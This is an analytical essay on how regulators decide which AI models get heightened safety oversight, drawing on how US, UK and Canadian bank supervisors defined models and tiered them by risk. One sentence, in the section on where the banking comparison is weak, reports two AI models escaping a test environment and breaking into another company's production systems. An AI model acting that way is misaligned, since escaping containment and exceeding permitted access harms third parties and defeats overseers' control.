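# Which AI systems should face heightened safety oversight: lessons from how bank supervisors defined and tiered models

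## What an oversight boundary has to do

An oversight boundary is a rule for deciding which things a supervisor examines closely. Supervisors need one because they never have enough people to examine everything. For example, the European Union's AI Office polices the most advanced AI models on the European market. When it gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, the unit that would use them had 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is too few to study every AI model in Europe, so the office needs a rule for choosing which ones to study. Bank supervisors have faced a version of this problem since 2011, when US agencies set out what counts as a "model" inside a bank and how much checking a model deserves. Their record is a reasonable place to look for what works and what fails in sorting AI systems.

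### What bank and AI supervisors do

A bank supervisor is a public agency that monitors licensed banks to keep them sound. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) shares this job with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. They examine, among other things, a bank's models, which are quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A bank that trusts a bad estimate may lend too much or hold too little capital. Supervisors call this danger model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) explained that it can arise from errors in a model or from people misusing a sound model or misunderstanding its limits. The agencies replaced that text in April 2026 but kept the principle that the more depends on a model, the more scrutiny it should get.

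Oversight of frontier AI, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, is much newer. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The US Congress has passed no comprehensive AI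 law, but California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they will find and limit severe risks.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes. It found that they broadly agree on asking developers for safety frameworks and risk assessments, but disagree over which companies, models and harms to cover.

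Most of the enacted rules for frontier models rely at least partly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Policy papers often confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. If a developer runs 10,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second, together they perform 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 FLOP, the figure in California's law, after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Legislators use training compute because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage.

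### The five parts of a boundary

Any boundary has five parts: the unit it applies to, the test, whoever applies the test, the tiers that result, and a way to change the rule.

An oversight boundary can be drawn around a model, a system (a model together with the software and tools around it), a use such as screening job applicants, or a whole company. The AI Act sets some duties for systems and others for general-purpose models. The choice matters because a danger can arise outside the boundary. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) favour regulating the company. They imagine a developer that guards a powerful algorithmic secret badly and loses it to a foreign adversary, a failure that a rule about the properties of models would not address. They also question whether dozens of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model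 just because each took less compute to train. They argue that drug regulators can work product by product because a drug rarely becomes riskier through something its maker does after shipping it, whereas a lapse in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. This is a good argument for looking beyond individual products, but unless its duties are selective, a rule that covers a whole company also covers activities that nobody has reason to worry about.

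The test is often a threshold. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study for the state's governor, define a threshold as "a simple decision rule" that compares a quantity of interest with a value, so that entities above the value face more regulatory scrutiny than those below it. Their examples include training compute set against 10^26 FLOP, and a US bank's assets set against $250 billion. They sort the possible quantities for AI into four groups:

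- properties of the developer, such as its number of employees;
- costs, such as money or training compute;
- properties of the model, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities;
- impact, such as the number of users.

Each kind has precedents outside AI. US workplace-safety rules partly exempt firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs, and the EU places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users.

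Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing among these quantities by starting from the law's purpose and then checking some practical matters, including when the number can first be known, how hard it is to measure and whether an outsider can verify it. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it learns a model's test results only after development and its number of users only after release. A duty to take care over training data is of little use if the developer learns only after release that it applied.

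Someone then has to apply the test. US supervisors let each bank make the first judgment about which of its models matter most. AI developers also tend to decide first, because they hold the figures. This lets a company quietly conclude that the rule does not cover it. Bommasani and colleagues warn of "widespread null compliance", in which firms produce nothing and outsiders cannot tell whether they are exempt or ignoring the law. They cite earlier AI policy in New York, which let regulated firms decide whether they were in scope. The AI Act partly remedies this by letting the AI Office designate a model on its own authority and having a scientific panel alert the office to models that the numerical criteria have missed.

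Tiers determine how much oversight a model receives once it is in scope. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank may do little more with an immaterial model than identify it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. More material models warrant far more rigorous oversight. The AI Act also has a light tier, in which developers of general-purpose models keep technical documentation and a copyright policy, and a heavier one for models that pose systemic risk. A bottom tier with few requirements makes mistakes about borderline systems less serious. If coverage only means an entry in a register, a supervisor can define the scope broadly.

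The last part is the procedure for changing the rule. The US bank agencies kept their 2011 definition of a model for fifteen years, which would be too long for most AI rules. Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as adjust its value. Rules also differ in who holds that power. According to CSIS, a draft of California's law would have had the attorney general report on smaller developers that might create catastrophic risk, but only the legislature could have brought them into scope. Legislators later dropped the provision. Designation by the AI Office is faster but gives companies less certainty about whether they will be covered next year. Even a law that has passed can leave its scope unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists which companies to cover among the decisions California faces as it puts its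 law into effect.

### Misses and needless burdens

Training compute, a company's assets and a count of users are all proxies, measurable quantities that a regulator uses in place of the risk it cares about. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law uses proxies all the time, but they criticize compute thresholds because training compute may track the risk badly. An imperfect proxy can catch harmless items (over-inclusion) and miss harmful ones (under-inclusion).

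Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and a threshold on some proxy for danger catches 12 models, 8 of them dangerous. The threshold misses 2 dangerous models and subjects 4 harmless ones to unnecessary oversight. Raising it would catch fewer models, and lowering it would catch more.

| Position of the line (invented figures) | Models caught | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models burdened |
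|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Original | 12 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Lower | 30 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

Lowering the line from its original position catches the last 2 dangerous models but also brings in 16 more harmless ones, or 8 needless reviews for each extra dangerous model caught. Moving from the higher line to the original one added only one needless review per dangerous model caught. Whether the lower line is worth the extra reviews depends on how much harm a missed model could do. Eight needless reviews are well worth doing to catch a model that could help somebody kill thousands of people, but not to catch one that would misprice a few small loans.

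That sum assumes the supervisor can carry out all 30 reviews. If its staff have time for only 12 thorough ones, spreading that time evenly over 30 models gives each model 40% of a thorough review, and the 8 dangerous models that the original line caught get less attention than before. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this worry about compute lines that cover more and more models as the technology advances, because covering too many draws scarce expertise away from the models that most need it.

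Moving the line reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better proxy or a second stage of review. A proxy that caught 12 models, including all 10 dangerous ones, would miss none and burden only 2 others. Without such a proxy, a supervisor can use the lower line as a low-effort first screen and fully examine only the models that still look worrying. Bommasani and colleagues similarly think that training compute, if lawmakers use it at all, works best as an initial filter.

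Real supervisors cannot fill in the table, because nobody tells them which models are dangerous. They also hear about one error sooner than the other, since a company that is needlessly burdened complains at once, while a dangerous model left out of oversight may go unnoticed until it does harm. Supervisors will therefore tend to face pressure to raise the line before they see evidence for lowering it.

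### A number or a judgement

Predictability is a big advantage of a numerical threshold. A developer can work out before training whether a 10^26 rule will apply, budget for compliance and hire the staff. The supervisor does not have to argue about how dangerous the model might be.

The same predictability lets a company plan around the line. Suppose that, under the original line in the example, one developer trims a dangerous model until it sits just below. The line now catches 11 models, 7 of them dangerous, and misses 3 dangerous ones. This is avoidance, because the developer has broken no rule. Misreporting the figure to get the same result would be evasion. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to have an incentive to keep models just under compute thresholds, and regulators to respond by auditing training practices. They expect this to be expensive for both sides without a matching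 gain in safety. The strength of the incentive probably depends on how burdensome the duties are. Few companies would weaken a flagship product to avoid publishing a document, though some might to avoid a long delay before release.

A boundary can instead rely on judgement. The 2026 bank guidance covers "complex" quantitative methods and reserves the most rigorous oversight for models of higher materiality, meaning that more depends on them. Engineers cannot design a model to fall just short of "complex", and such terms can cover cases the agencies did not foresee. But banks cannot always tell in advance what the terms cover, and two examiners may read them differently. Staff who decide whether their own tool is complex may save themselves work by deciding that it is not. Judgement also takes expertise, which is a small supervisor's scarcest resource.

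In practice, regulators combine a numerical threshold with judgment. The US bank agencies expect their guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, but note that it may also be relevant to smaller banks with significant exposure to model risk. The AI Act uses training compute as its default criterion but lets the regulator consider other evidence, such as a model's capabilities or its number of business users. The threshold then settles ordinary cases with little effort, so regulators and companies can focus on arguing about the exceptions. A company that deliberately stays under the threshold still has to consider that the regulator might treat it as an exception, provided the regulator uses that power often enough to make the threat credible.

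### Where the comparison with banks is weak

When a bank's model fails, the bank is usually the first to suffer. The Federal Reserve now defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and its 2011 version listed financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. Customers and taxpayers can suffer too, especially in a crisis, but self-interest gives a bank a reason to find its bad models. Frontier AI can hurt people who have no dealings with the developer. Stan reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. The state laws cover much worse harm, with thresholds for catastrophic harm of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Letting the regulated company do the first sorting is riskier when others may bear the loss.

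Banks also need a licence, and supervisors already oversee them regardless of which models they use. The 2026 guidance is not itself enforceable, but the agencies can still act against a bank whose poor handling of model risk amounts to an unsafe practice. A spreadsheet that falls outside the definition of a model is still inside a supervised bank. AI developers need no licence to train a frontier model, although CSIS notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023. For these developers, the boundary may determine whether a safety supervisor looks at the company at all, so wrongly excluding a model can leave its dangers without any outside scrutiny.

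Bank models are also easier to check than general-purpose AI models, because a bank that forecast a 2% default rate can wait and count the defaults. There is no long record of catastrophes for checking estimates of a general-purpose model's potential to cause one. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that legislators will struggle even to foresee how people will use such models.

Finally, the bank agencies have not yet applied their current approach to generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy). They left both out of the 2026 guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced that the agencies would first ask for information on how banks use them.

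## How bank supervisors define a model

Bankers call the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance SR 11-7 and its April 2026 replacement SR 26-2. Between the two, supervisors in other countries wrote their own definitions of a model. The UK's is in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), or SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions completed the latest version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027.

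All four texts describe a model as something that takes in data, processes it by some method and produces a result. They differ on which methods and results count, so a tool may need independent checking in London but not in New York.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

| Part of the definition | US, 2011 (SR 11-7) | UK, 2023 (SS1/23) | Canada, 2025 (E-23) | US, 2026 (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
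| Kind of thing | Quantitative method, system or approach | Same as US, 2011 | Any application of certain assumptions or techniques | *Complex* quantitative method, system or approach |
| What it applies | Statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions | Same as US, 2011 | Theoretical, empirical or judgemental assumptions, or statistical techniques, including AI | Statistical, economic or financial theories |
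| Inputs | Data, including expert judgement | Data, including expert judgement | Data, with any assumptions | Data |
| Output | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative output | Results | Quantitative estimates |
| Express exclusions | None | None | None | Simple arithmetic; rule-based software with no underlying theory; generative and agentic AI |

The definition covers only quantitative methods, so it excludes a credit committee that discusses a loan and votes on it. But the Federal Reserve did not intend even this broad definition to cover everything a bank should control. In 2011 it accepted that such qualitative approaches were not models, but added in a footnote that banks should also keep them under a rigorous control process.

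The list of theories, techniques and assumptions determines how much theory or technique a tool must use to count as a model. The 2011 wording required very little. Suppose a bank knows that the one-year interest rate is 4% and the three-year rate is 5%, and draws a straight line between them to get 4.5% for two years. That is a mathematical technique with hardly any financial theory behind it, and in 2011 it was enough. The 2026 definition drops the words "mathematical", "techniques" and "assumptions", so a bank could now argue that the straight line is not a model. It could argue the same about a program that works out the cheapest schedule for refilling cash machines, since the program uses the mathematics of optimization but nothing that a statistician or an economist would call a theory.

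An "estimate" is a number that could turn out to be wrong, such as a forecast of tomorrow's deposits, as opposed to a total of yesterday's. The British definition requires only an output, which can be qualitative, so it covers a tool that sorts applicants into "approve" and "refer" without producing a number. Canada's definition requires results, which is broader still.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority applies its principles to every model that informs a business decision, "regardless of technology". It also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that are not models but have a large effect on decisions. However, its statement covers only firms with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, so the British experience will provide little evidence of how much a broad definition burdens small banks. Canada's guideline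 also defines models broadly, but it applies to a wider range of firms, including insurers.

### What the 2026 definition took away

The US agencies did not define "complex". Elsewhere in the 2026 guidance, they say complexity raises a model's inherent risk, and they also list the number of assumptions and the quality of the inputs as risk factors. In 2011, the Federal Reserve likewise listed complexity, uncertain inputs, breadth of use and potential impact as factors that increase model risk, but a tool did not need any of them to count as a model. Under the 2026 guidance, a tool must be complex to count as a model, whatever its impact.

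This is an awkward choice because a simple formula can carry a lot of risk. Suppose a bank estimates losses on $50 billion of mortgages by multiplying the balance by a 2% default rate and by the 30% of each defaulted loan that it expects to lose. The estimate is $300 million, but if the true default rate is 4%, losses will be $600 million and the bank will be $300 million short. A reviewer who decides that two multiplications are not complex has no reason to ask how much money depends on them.

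The agencies also removed a sentence from the 2011 definition that expressly covered approaches with partly or wholly qualitative inputs, provided the output was a number. Removing the sentence does not exclude these approaches. The Federal Reserve still asks banks to document the qualitative judgements in a model's design, and recommends comparing forecasts with outcomes when a design relies heavily on expert opinion. But a validator who wants to review a judgement-based tool can no longer cite a sentence that puts it in scope.

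Two exclusions deal with ordinary software. The first covers simple arithmetic calculations, "such as those found within spreadsheets", but a complex valuation built in Excel is still a model. The second covers deterministic rule-based processes and software, which always treat the same input the same way, if no statistical, economic or financial theory underpins their design or use. Without the condition about theory, this exclusion could also cover most credit scores, which are deterministic once a bank has built them.

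### Five tools, four answers

The table below applies each definition to five common tools. The answers are interpretations of the definitions' wording, and a supervisor could rule differently in a particular case.

| Tool | US, 2011 | UK, 2023 | Canada, 2025 | US, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical credit score | In | In | In | In |
| Fixed-rule money-laundering alert | Arguable | Probably out, but may need similar controls | Probably in | Out, unless theory underpins the rule |
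| Present-value spreadsheet | In | In | In | Probably out |
| Expert-judgement scorecard | In, expressly | In | In | Doubtful |
| Language model that drafts credit memos | Probably out | Probably in | In | Out, expressly |

**The credit score** is easy to classify as a model. A bank measures how income, debts and missed payments were related to default in thousands of past loans, then uses the result to estimate each new applicant's probability of defaulting. The agencies state that their principles apply to traditional statistical models, which include credit scoring even when the formula has only five inputs and might not seem complex. The OCC withdrew its separate 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring in April 2026, leaving the general text to cover it.

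**The money-laundering alert** might flag any customer who makes three cash deposits above $9,000 in a week. It applies no theory, and a flag is not obviously an estimate, but somebody had to assume what a launderer's deposits look like, and the 2011 definition included assumptions. The question was difficult enough that the agencies issued a separate statement in 2021 on how the guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems, which they withdrew along with the old definition. Under the 2026 exclusion, the treatment of identical software can depend on how the bank chose the $9,000 threshold. If a compliance officer picked it from experience, the rule is excluded. If an analyst picked it because only 1% of customers ever exceed it, statistics arguably underpin the design and the exclusion may not apply.

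**The present-value spreadsheet** converts future payments into today's money. Three annual payments of $1,000, discounted at 5% a year, are worth 1,000/1.05 + 1,000/1.05² + 1,000/1.05³, or about $2,723. At 7% they are worth about $2,624. The 2011 definition covered this spreadsheet because the method comes from financial theory and the discount rate is an assumption. The 2026 definition requires complexity, and it is hard to call three divisions and a sum complex. It also excludes arithmetic and rule-based software with no underlying theory, but it is unclear whether the condition about theory applies to both or only to the software.

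The scorecard adds up loan officers' ratings, from one to five, of a company's management, market and accounts. The deleted sentence about judgement was meant to cover exactly this kind of method. Without that sentence, the scorecard looks like simple arithmetic on opinions, unless the bank used its past defaults to choose the weights.

A memo-writing tool reads a borrower's accounts and drafts the document that a loan committee will use. The 2011 US definition probably didn't cover it because its output is text. If the tool also proposed a probability of default, the definition would have covered it, since, according to a commentary in Open Banker, AI that "produces quantitative estimates qualifies as a model". The British definition accepts qualitative output and Canada's names AI, so both cover the tool even when it produces only text. The US agencies now exclude it whether it produces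 text or numbers.

The credit score is therefore the only case on which American and Canadian supervisors clearly agree. A bank with large operations in both countries will probably have to keep the longer list of models anyway.

### Generative and agentic AI

The exclusion that has drawn the most attention covers only generative and agentic AI, so a machine-learning system that scores card payments for fraud is still a model. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, a speech she gave as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Bowman (2026) described the new scope as "traditional models and basic AI applications". She justified the narrower scope by saying that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, but she gave no examples.

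The guidance defines neither "generative" nor "agentic", so it is unclear whether a language model adapted to output only a default probability still counts as generative AI. If it does, a bank that replaces its old credit score with such a model takes the tool out of scope, even though the lending decision and the potential loss are unchanged. Defining scope by technology will keep producing cases like this as banks replace one technology with another.

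Banks still have to govern tools that the guidance does not cover. The footnote that excludes this kind of AI directs them to use their existing risk management to choose controls for those tools. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that the exclusion reflects how quickly the technology is changing and leaves banks' obligation to deal with its risks intact. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepted that the old framework fitted language models badly, but objected to removing it without a replacement. It focused mainly on the risk from networks of agents, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input and a mistake can spread through many agents before anyone notices. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance already provides for banks to assess risk in aggregate,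 including dependencies among models, but the footnote excludes agents.

Without waiting for a replacement, examiners were asking banks about AI during routine examinations by June 2026, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cited Reuters. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers from their umbrella group in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general asked Congress that same month to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies.

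The most substantial federal step so far is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners issued on 4 November. Following an executive order, the OCC uses the term for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, whereas in AI research it means a system far beyond human ability. The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. It creates no new expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out, but it suggests what examiners may ask. It also brings back some of the excluded material by treating certain model risk principles as potentially instructive for these systems.

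The three federal agencies promised a separate request for information in April. The OCC expected it "in the near future" and said it would cover model risk management in general as well as banks' use of AI. It appears not to have come out by early December 2026, so its questions are not known. It can be mistaken for a March 2021 request, in which five federal agencies asked how financial institutions were using AI, how they governed and controlled it, and what difficulties they had in developing and adopting it, according to RegReport's *Agencies' RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention, underwriting* (2021).

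### How much force the guidance has

SR 11-7 was guidance, but it was worded almost like a rule. The Federal Reserve wrote that all banking organizations "should ensure" that their policies matched its principles and "supervisory expectations". In 2026 the agencies wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", meaning written findings in which examiners require a bank's management to fix something, usually well before any fine or formal order.

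The sentence changes less than it appears to. The agencies support it by citing regulations they adopted in 2021, which bar examiners from criticizing a bank merely for departing from guidance of any kind. The agencies can still act against unsafe practices, but an examiner who finds an unchecked model now has to explain why leaving it unchecked endangers the bank or breaks a law, not just cite the guidance.

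The legal status of the old guidance, SR 11-7, was disputed. American Banker reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can then vote them down. A finding under the Act concerns whether Congress had its chance to object, and does not make guidance binding on banks. The article therefore overstated the finding when it took it to mean that SR 11-7 carried full supervisory expectations whatever its label.

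### The fight over SR 11-7

In April 2025 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, called for the repeal of SR 11-7. By November some Republicans supported the repeal, the trade publication Risk.net reported in *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say 'no'*. House Republicans asked the agencies to rescind SR 11-7 and three other documents, according to FindKnowDo's *House Republicans Urge Rescission of Four Banking Guidance Documents*. They argued that the agencies had issued the documents improperly under the Congressional Review Act and that the documents held back economic growth.

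The executives who ran model risk departments inside the banks objected to repealing the guidance. They wanted supervisors and auditors to treat models consistently, and a common text helped with that. Both sides had a stake in the outcome. The banks that fund the lobby also pay for model reviews, and the executives' departments owed much of their authority to the guidance. Still, the executives worked with the guidance every day and knew which reviews had found something, so their objection deserves a little weight.

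When the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, a model risk executive told Risk.net that "everybody is in a state of mass confusion, because nobody knows what to do" (*Hopes, fears and 'mass confusion'*). The Federal Reserve had spent fifteen years asking banks to align their internal policies with the 2011 text, so each bank had to decide whether to keep a definition that its supervisor had abandoned. The OCC also withdrew the handbook its examiners had used to interpret that guidance. Other banks welcomed the chance to put their most important reviews first.

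### What each definition costs

The best-known estimate of the delay caused by a broad definition comes from the Bank Policy Institute. In an October 2025 letter to the White House, it said the old guidance had delayed AI tools by up to nine months, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025). This is a lobby group's figure for the worst cases, and it doesn't account for any faults the reviews found. The complaint still deserves attention, because an overly broad definition can reduce safety as well as convenience. Some of the tools were for detecting fraud, and if a good fraud detector waits nine months for review, customers lose money in the meantime.

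Much of the cost came from the requirements that applied once a tool counted as a model. The Federal Reserve asked banks to review every model at least once a year. If a hypothetical bank had 2,000 borderline tools and each took one day to review, it would need about nine full-time staff for those tools alone, before reviewing the models that matter most. The 2011 text did allow simpler arrangements for models with less impact, and the yearly review was meant only to check whether existing validation was still sufficient, which is less work than validating again. Some readers evidently missed this difference, because in 2025 the OCC had to explain that its guidance did not require community banks, which are small local lenders, to validate their models annually. A broad definition with very light requirements for the lowest tier would have avoided a good part of this expense.

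A narrow definition saves that effort, but its main drawback is that banks can lose track of the tools it excludes. Banks keep their inventories for models, so a tool that no longer counts as a model can drop off the inventory, and then nothing prompts anyone to notice if it becomes important. Under the 2026 guidance, banks should monitor immaterial models in case they become material. For simple formulas that never counted as models, the guidance has only a general instruction to manage risk sensibly.

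The case for treating generative AI separately is stronger than the case for the word "complex", because bank validators can check a forecast default rate against later defaults but cannot check an AI-generated memo that way. However, the agencies could have exempted generative AI tools from unsuitable tests and still asked banks to list them.

Seven months after the narrower definition appeared, the OCC suggested that examiners classify AI by the potential consequences of failure, the authority given to the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. Under the April definition, the guidance doesn't cover the payment agent, both because it is rule-based software and because it is agentic AI.

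## How banks sort models by risk

Once a bank has decided that a tool is a model, it has to decide how much checking the model needs. Most banks do this by tiering, which means sorting models into a few classes that each carry a different workload. The usual sequence is:

1. The model's owner enters it in the model inventory, the bank's register of the models it uses or is developing.
2. The owner and the model risk team score it on a few characteristics, such as the size of the portfolio it affects.
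3. The score places it in a tier, usually one of three or four.
4. The tier sets how thoroughly validators test the model, how often they come back to it and how closely staff monitor its results.

Model inventories vary widely in size. Risk.net's *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026) found that some banks had 25 to 74 models, while one global US bank had between 2,500 and 4,999. Many inventories are also incomplete, and models missing from them will not get a tier. In a survey of banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Deloitte (2025) found that a quarter had less than 75% of their models in a formal inventory.

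Banks that don't tier their models can run into trouble. *Model risk tiering*, a study of industry practice by Kiritz, Ravitz and Levonian in the Journal of Risk Model Validation, describes a bank that validated every model to the same high standard. The work overwhelmed its validators, and the delays held up the business. Because the bank had no light tier, its model risk team tried to cut the load by narrowing its definition of a model, excluding every non-statistical model from its rules. This caused serious problems with supervisors over judgement-based models for stress testing and for detecting money laundering.

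### Materiality and inherent risk

Under the 2026 US guidance, a bank first judges a model's materiality by its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, which the bank can measure by the size of the portfolio it covers. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and the Federal Reserve regards models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk as generally riskier than others. Either factor can make a model highly material, even one that covers a small portfolio, if the bank's regulatory capital depends on it.

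A model's inherent risk comes from its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. Its overall risk also takes materiality into account. Kiritz and colleagues compare this with credit analysis, where a lender considers both how likely a borrower is to default and how much the lender would then lose. A complex model that picks recipients for a marketing letter may well be wrong, but its errors would do little harm. Errors are less likely in a simple forecast of deposits, but one could leave the bank short of cash.

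The guidance gives no formula for combining the two. A bank decides whether a model is immaterial based on exposure and purpose alone, not inherent risk. If the model is immaterial, the bank may need only to identify and monitor it. This is sensible as long as the bank has judged exposure and purpose correctly and neither changes. Both would change if, for example, a lender started using its marketing model to set credit limits, even if the code stayed the same.

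British banks rate every model separately for materiality and complexity. The Prudential Regulation Authority defines materiality much as the US agencies do, though it also mentions the number of customers affected and the possible effect on the bank's solvency. Its complexity rating covers most of what the US agencies call inherent risk, and how widely the bank uses the model. For newer technology, a bank may also consider how hard the model is to explain and whether its data or design could introduce bias.

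According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023), seven of the 26 respondents to the British consultation thought the proposed approach to rating model complexity was too prescriptive and feared it would produce tiering methods nobody could follow. The regulator kept the complexity rating but let banks choose the factors behind it. Respondents also asked for a stated minimum of validation for the lowest tier, which the regulator refused because no single minimum would suit every firm and model. A written minimum would give a bank something to point to when an examiner wants more.

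Generative and agentic AI, which the US guidance leaves out, needs a somewhat different list of risk factors. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC's November framework suggests considering a system's authority, the human oversight it gets, and whether its decisions can be reversed. The April scheme mentions none of these. It was written for models that produce estimates, which have no effect until somebody acts on them.

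### Scorecards and decision trees

Kiritz and colleagues found that banks use two kinds of tool to assign models to risk tiers. They drew on their experience as consultants, former supervisors and heads of model risk teams, so they explain well how the tools work but don't count how many banks follow each practice.

A few banks use a decision tree. In one that Mankotia and Joshi proposed in 2013, the user first asks whether the model measures risk, price or value. If it doesn't, it goes in the low tier. If it does, the user asks whether the bank relies on it for critical decisions or for regulatory or financial reporting. If so, the model is high-tier when its exposure exceeds a threshold and moderate otherwise. Models that aren't used in these ways are moderate or low. A tree like this is easy to follow, but its yes-or-no questions are crude and tend to concentrate models in the upper tiers.

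Most banks prefer a scorecard, which rates a model on several characteristics and adds up the weighted points. Kiritz and colleagues' sample scorecard has four factors: materiality, regulatory exposure, complexity and how the bank operates the model. A model needs 50 points out of 100 for tier 2 and 80 for tier 1, but overrides can change the result. One model in the sample scores 59 but goes into tier 1 because the bank uses it in capital stress tests. The head of model risk can also add points when a score seems too low.

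Scorecards normally measure a model's risk before accounting for controls such as validation. If a clean validation lowered a model's tier, the bank would check the model less, its risk would rise, and the bank would move it back to a higher tier at the next review.

Calibration means choosing the weights and thresholds. A bank without existing tiers picks weights that seem reasonable, scores its inventory, and adjusts the weights until the results look right to its experts. The first attempt often puts too many models in the top tier. As a rule of thumb, Kiritz and colleagues consider a tier too narrow if it holds less than about 10% of the inventory, and an upper tier too broad if it holds more than 30–40%. A bank that already has tiers can use regression to find the weights that best reproduce those tiers.

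Neither method uses data on which models later failed. The regression is fitted to the bank's earlier opinions, so it reproduces their mistakes. Kiritz and colleagues therefore conclude that the tools mainly "systematize the application of judgment" and do not measure risk directly. Measuring risk would require estimating how much harm a serious error could do, and experts who try often find that the figure is enormous or impossible to determine. Many banks therefore use something they can observe, such as the value of the loans.

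The tiers are also relative, so a bank that replaced all its models with riskier ones could recalibrate its scorecard and still report the same share in tier 1.

Even so, banks largely agree on which models are riskiest. In a 2026 survey by the industry association ProSight, 88% counted models that forecast expected credit losses among their highest-risk, and 80% counted models used to manage the balance between assets and liabilities. Silicon Valley Bank illustrates why the second group matters. The Federal Reserve concluded that the bank had failed to assess and manage its interest-rate risk. Banks typically assess that risk with models, as RMA, an association of risk managers, noted in its 2024 survey report. The choice of weights probably matters most for models near a threshold.

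### A worked scorecard

The illustrative scorecard below rates a model that predicts defaults on $24 billion of small-business loans. The bank gives each model 1 to 4 points on each of four weighted characteristics, with 4 the riskiest. For each characteristic, it divides the points by 4 and multiplies by the weight, then adds up the results. A total of at least 75 means tier 1, from 50 to just under 75 means tier 2, and anything lower means tier 3. For exposure, one of the four characteristics, a model gets 4 points above $20 billion and 3 points between $10 billion and $20 billion.

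| Characteristic | Original | Weight moved from exposure to complexity | Portfolio split (each half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 40 × 4/4 = 40 | 30 × 4/4 = 30 | 40 × 3/4 = 30 |
| Purpose | 30 × 3/4 = 22.5 | 30 × 3/4 = 22.5 | 30 × 3/4 = 22.5 |
| Complexity | 20 × 2/4 = 10 | 30 × 2/4 = 15 | 20 × 2/4 = 10 |
| Weakness of data | 10 × 2/4 = 5 | 10 × 2/4 = 5 | 10 × 2/4 = 5 |
| **Total** | **77.5** | **72.5** | **67.5** |
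| **Tier** | **1** | **2** | **2** |

Suppose the bank decides that complexity matters more and raises its weight from 20 to 30, taking the 10 points from exposure. The model drops to tier 2, although neither the model nor the loans have changed. Both sets of weights are defensible, so a validator who objected would struggle to show that the new ones were wrong.

Splitting the portfolio has a similar effect. If the bank uses separate copies of the model for its northern and southern customers, each copy covers $12 billion and falls into tier 2. The bank may have an honest reason, such as different default patterns in the two regions. But the same method is still used for decisions on $24 billion of loans, and no tier 1 model covers them any longer. The bank can prevent this by scoring related models on their combined exposure.

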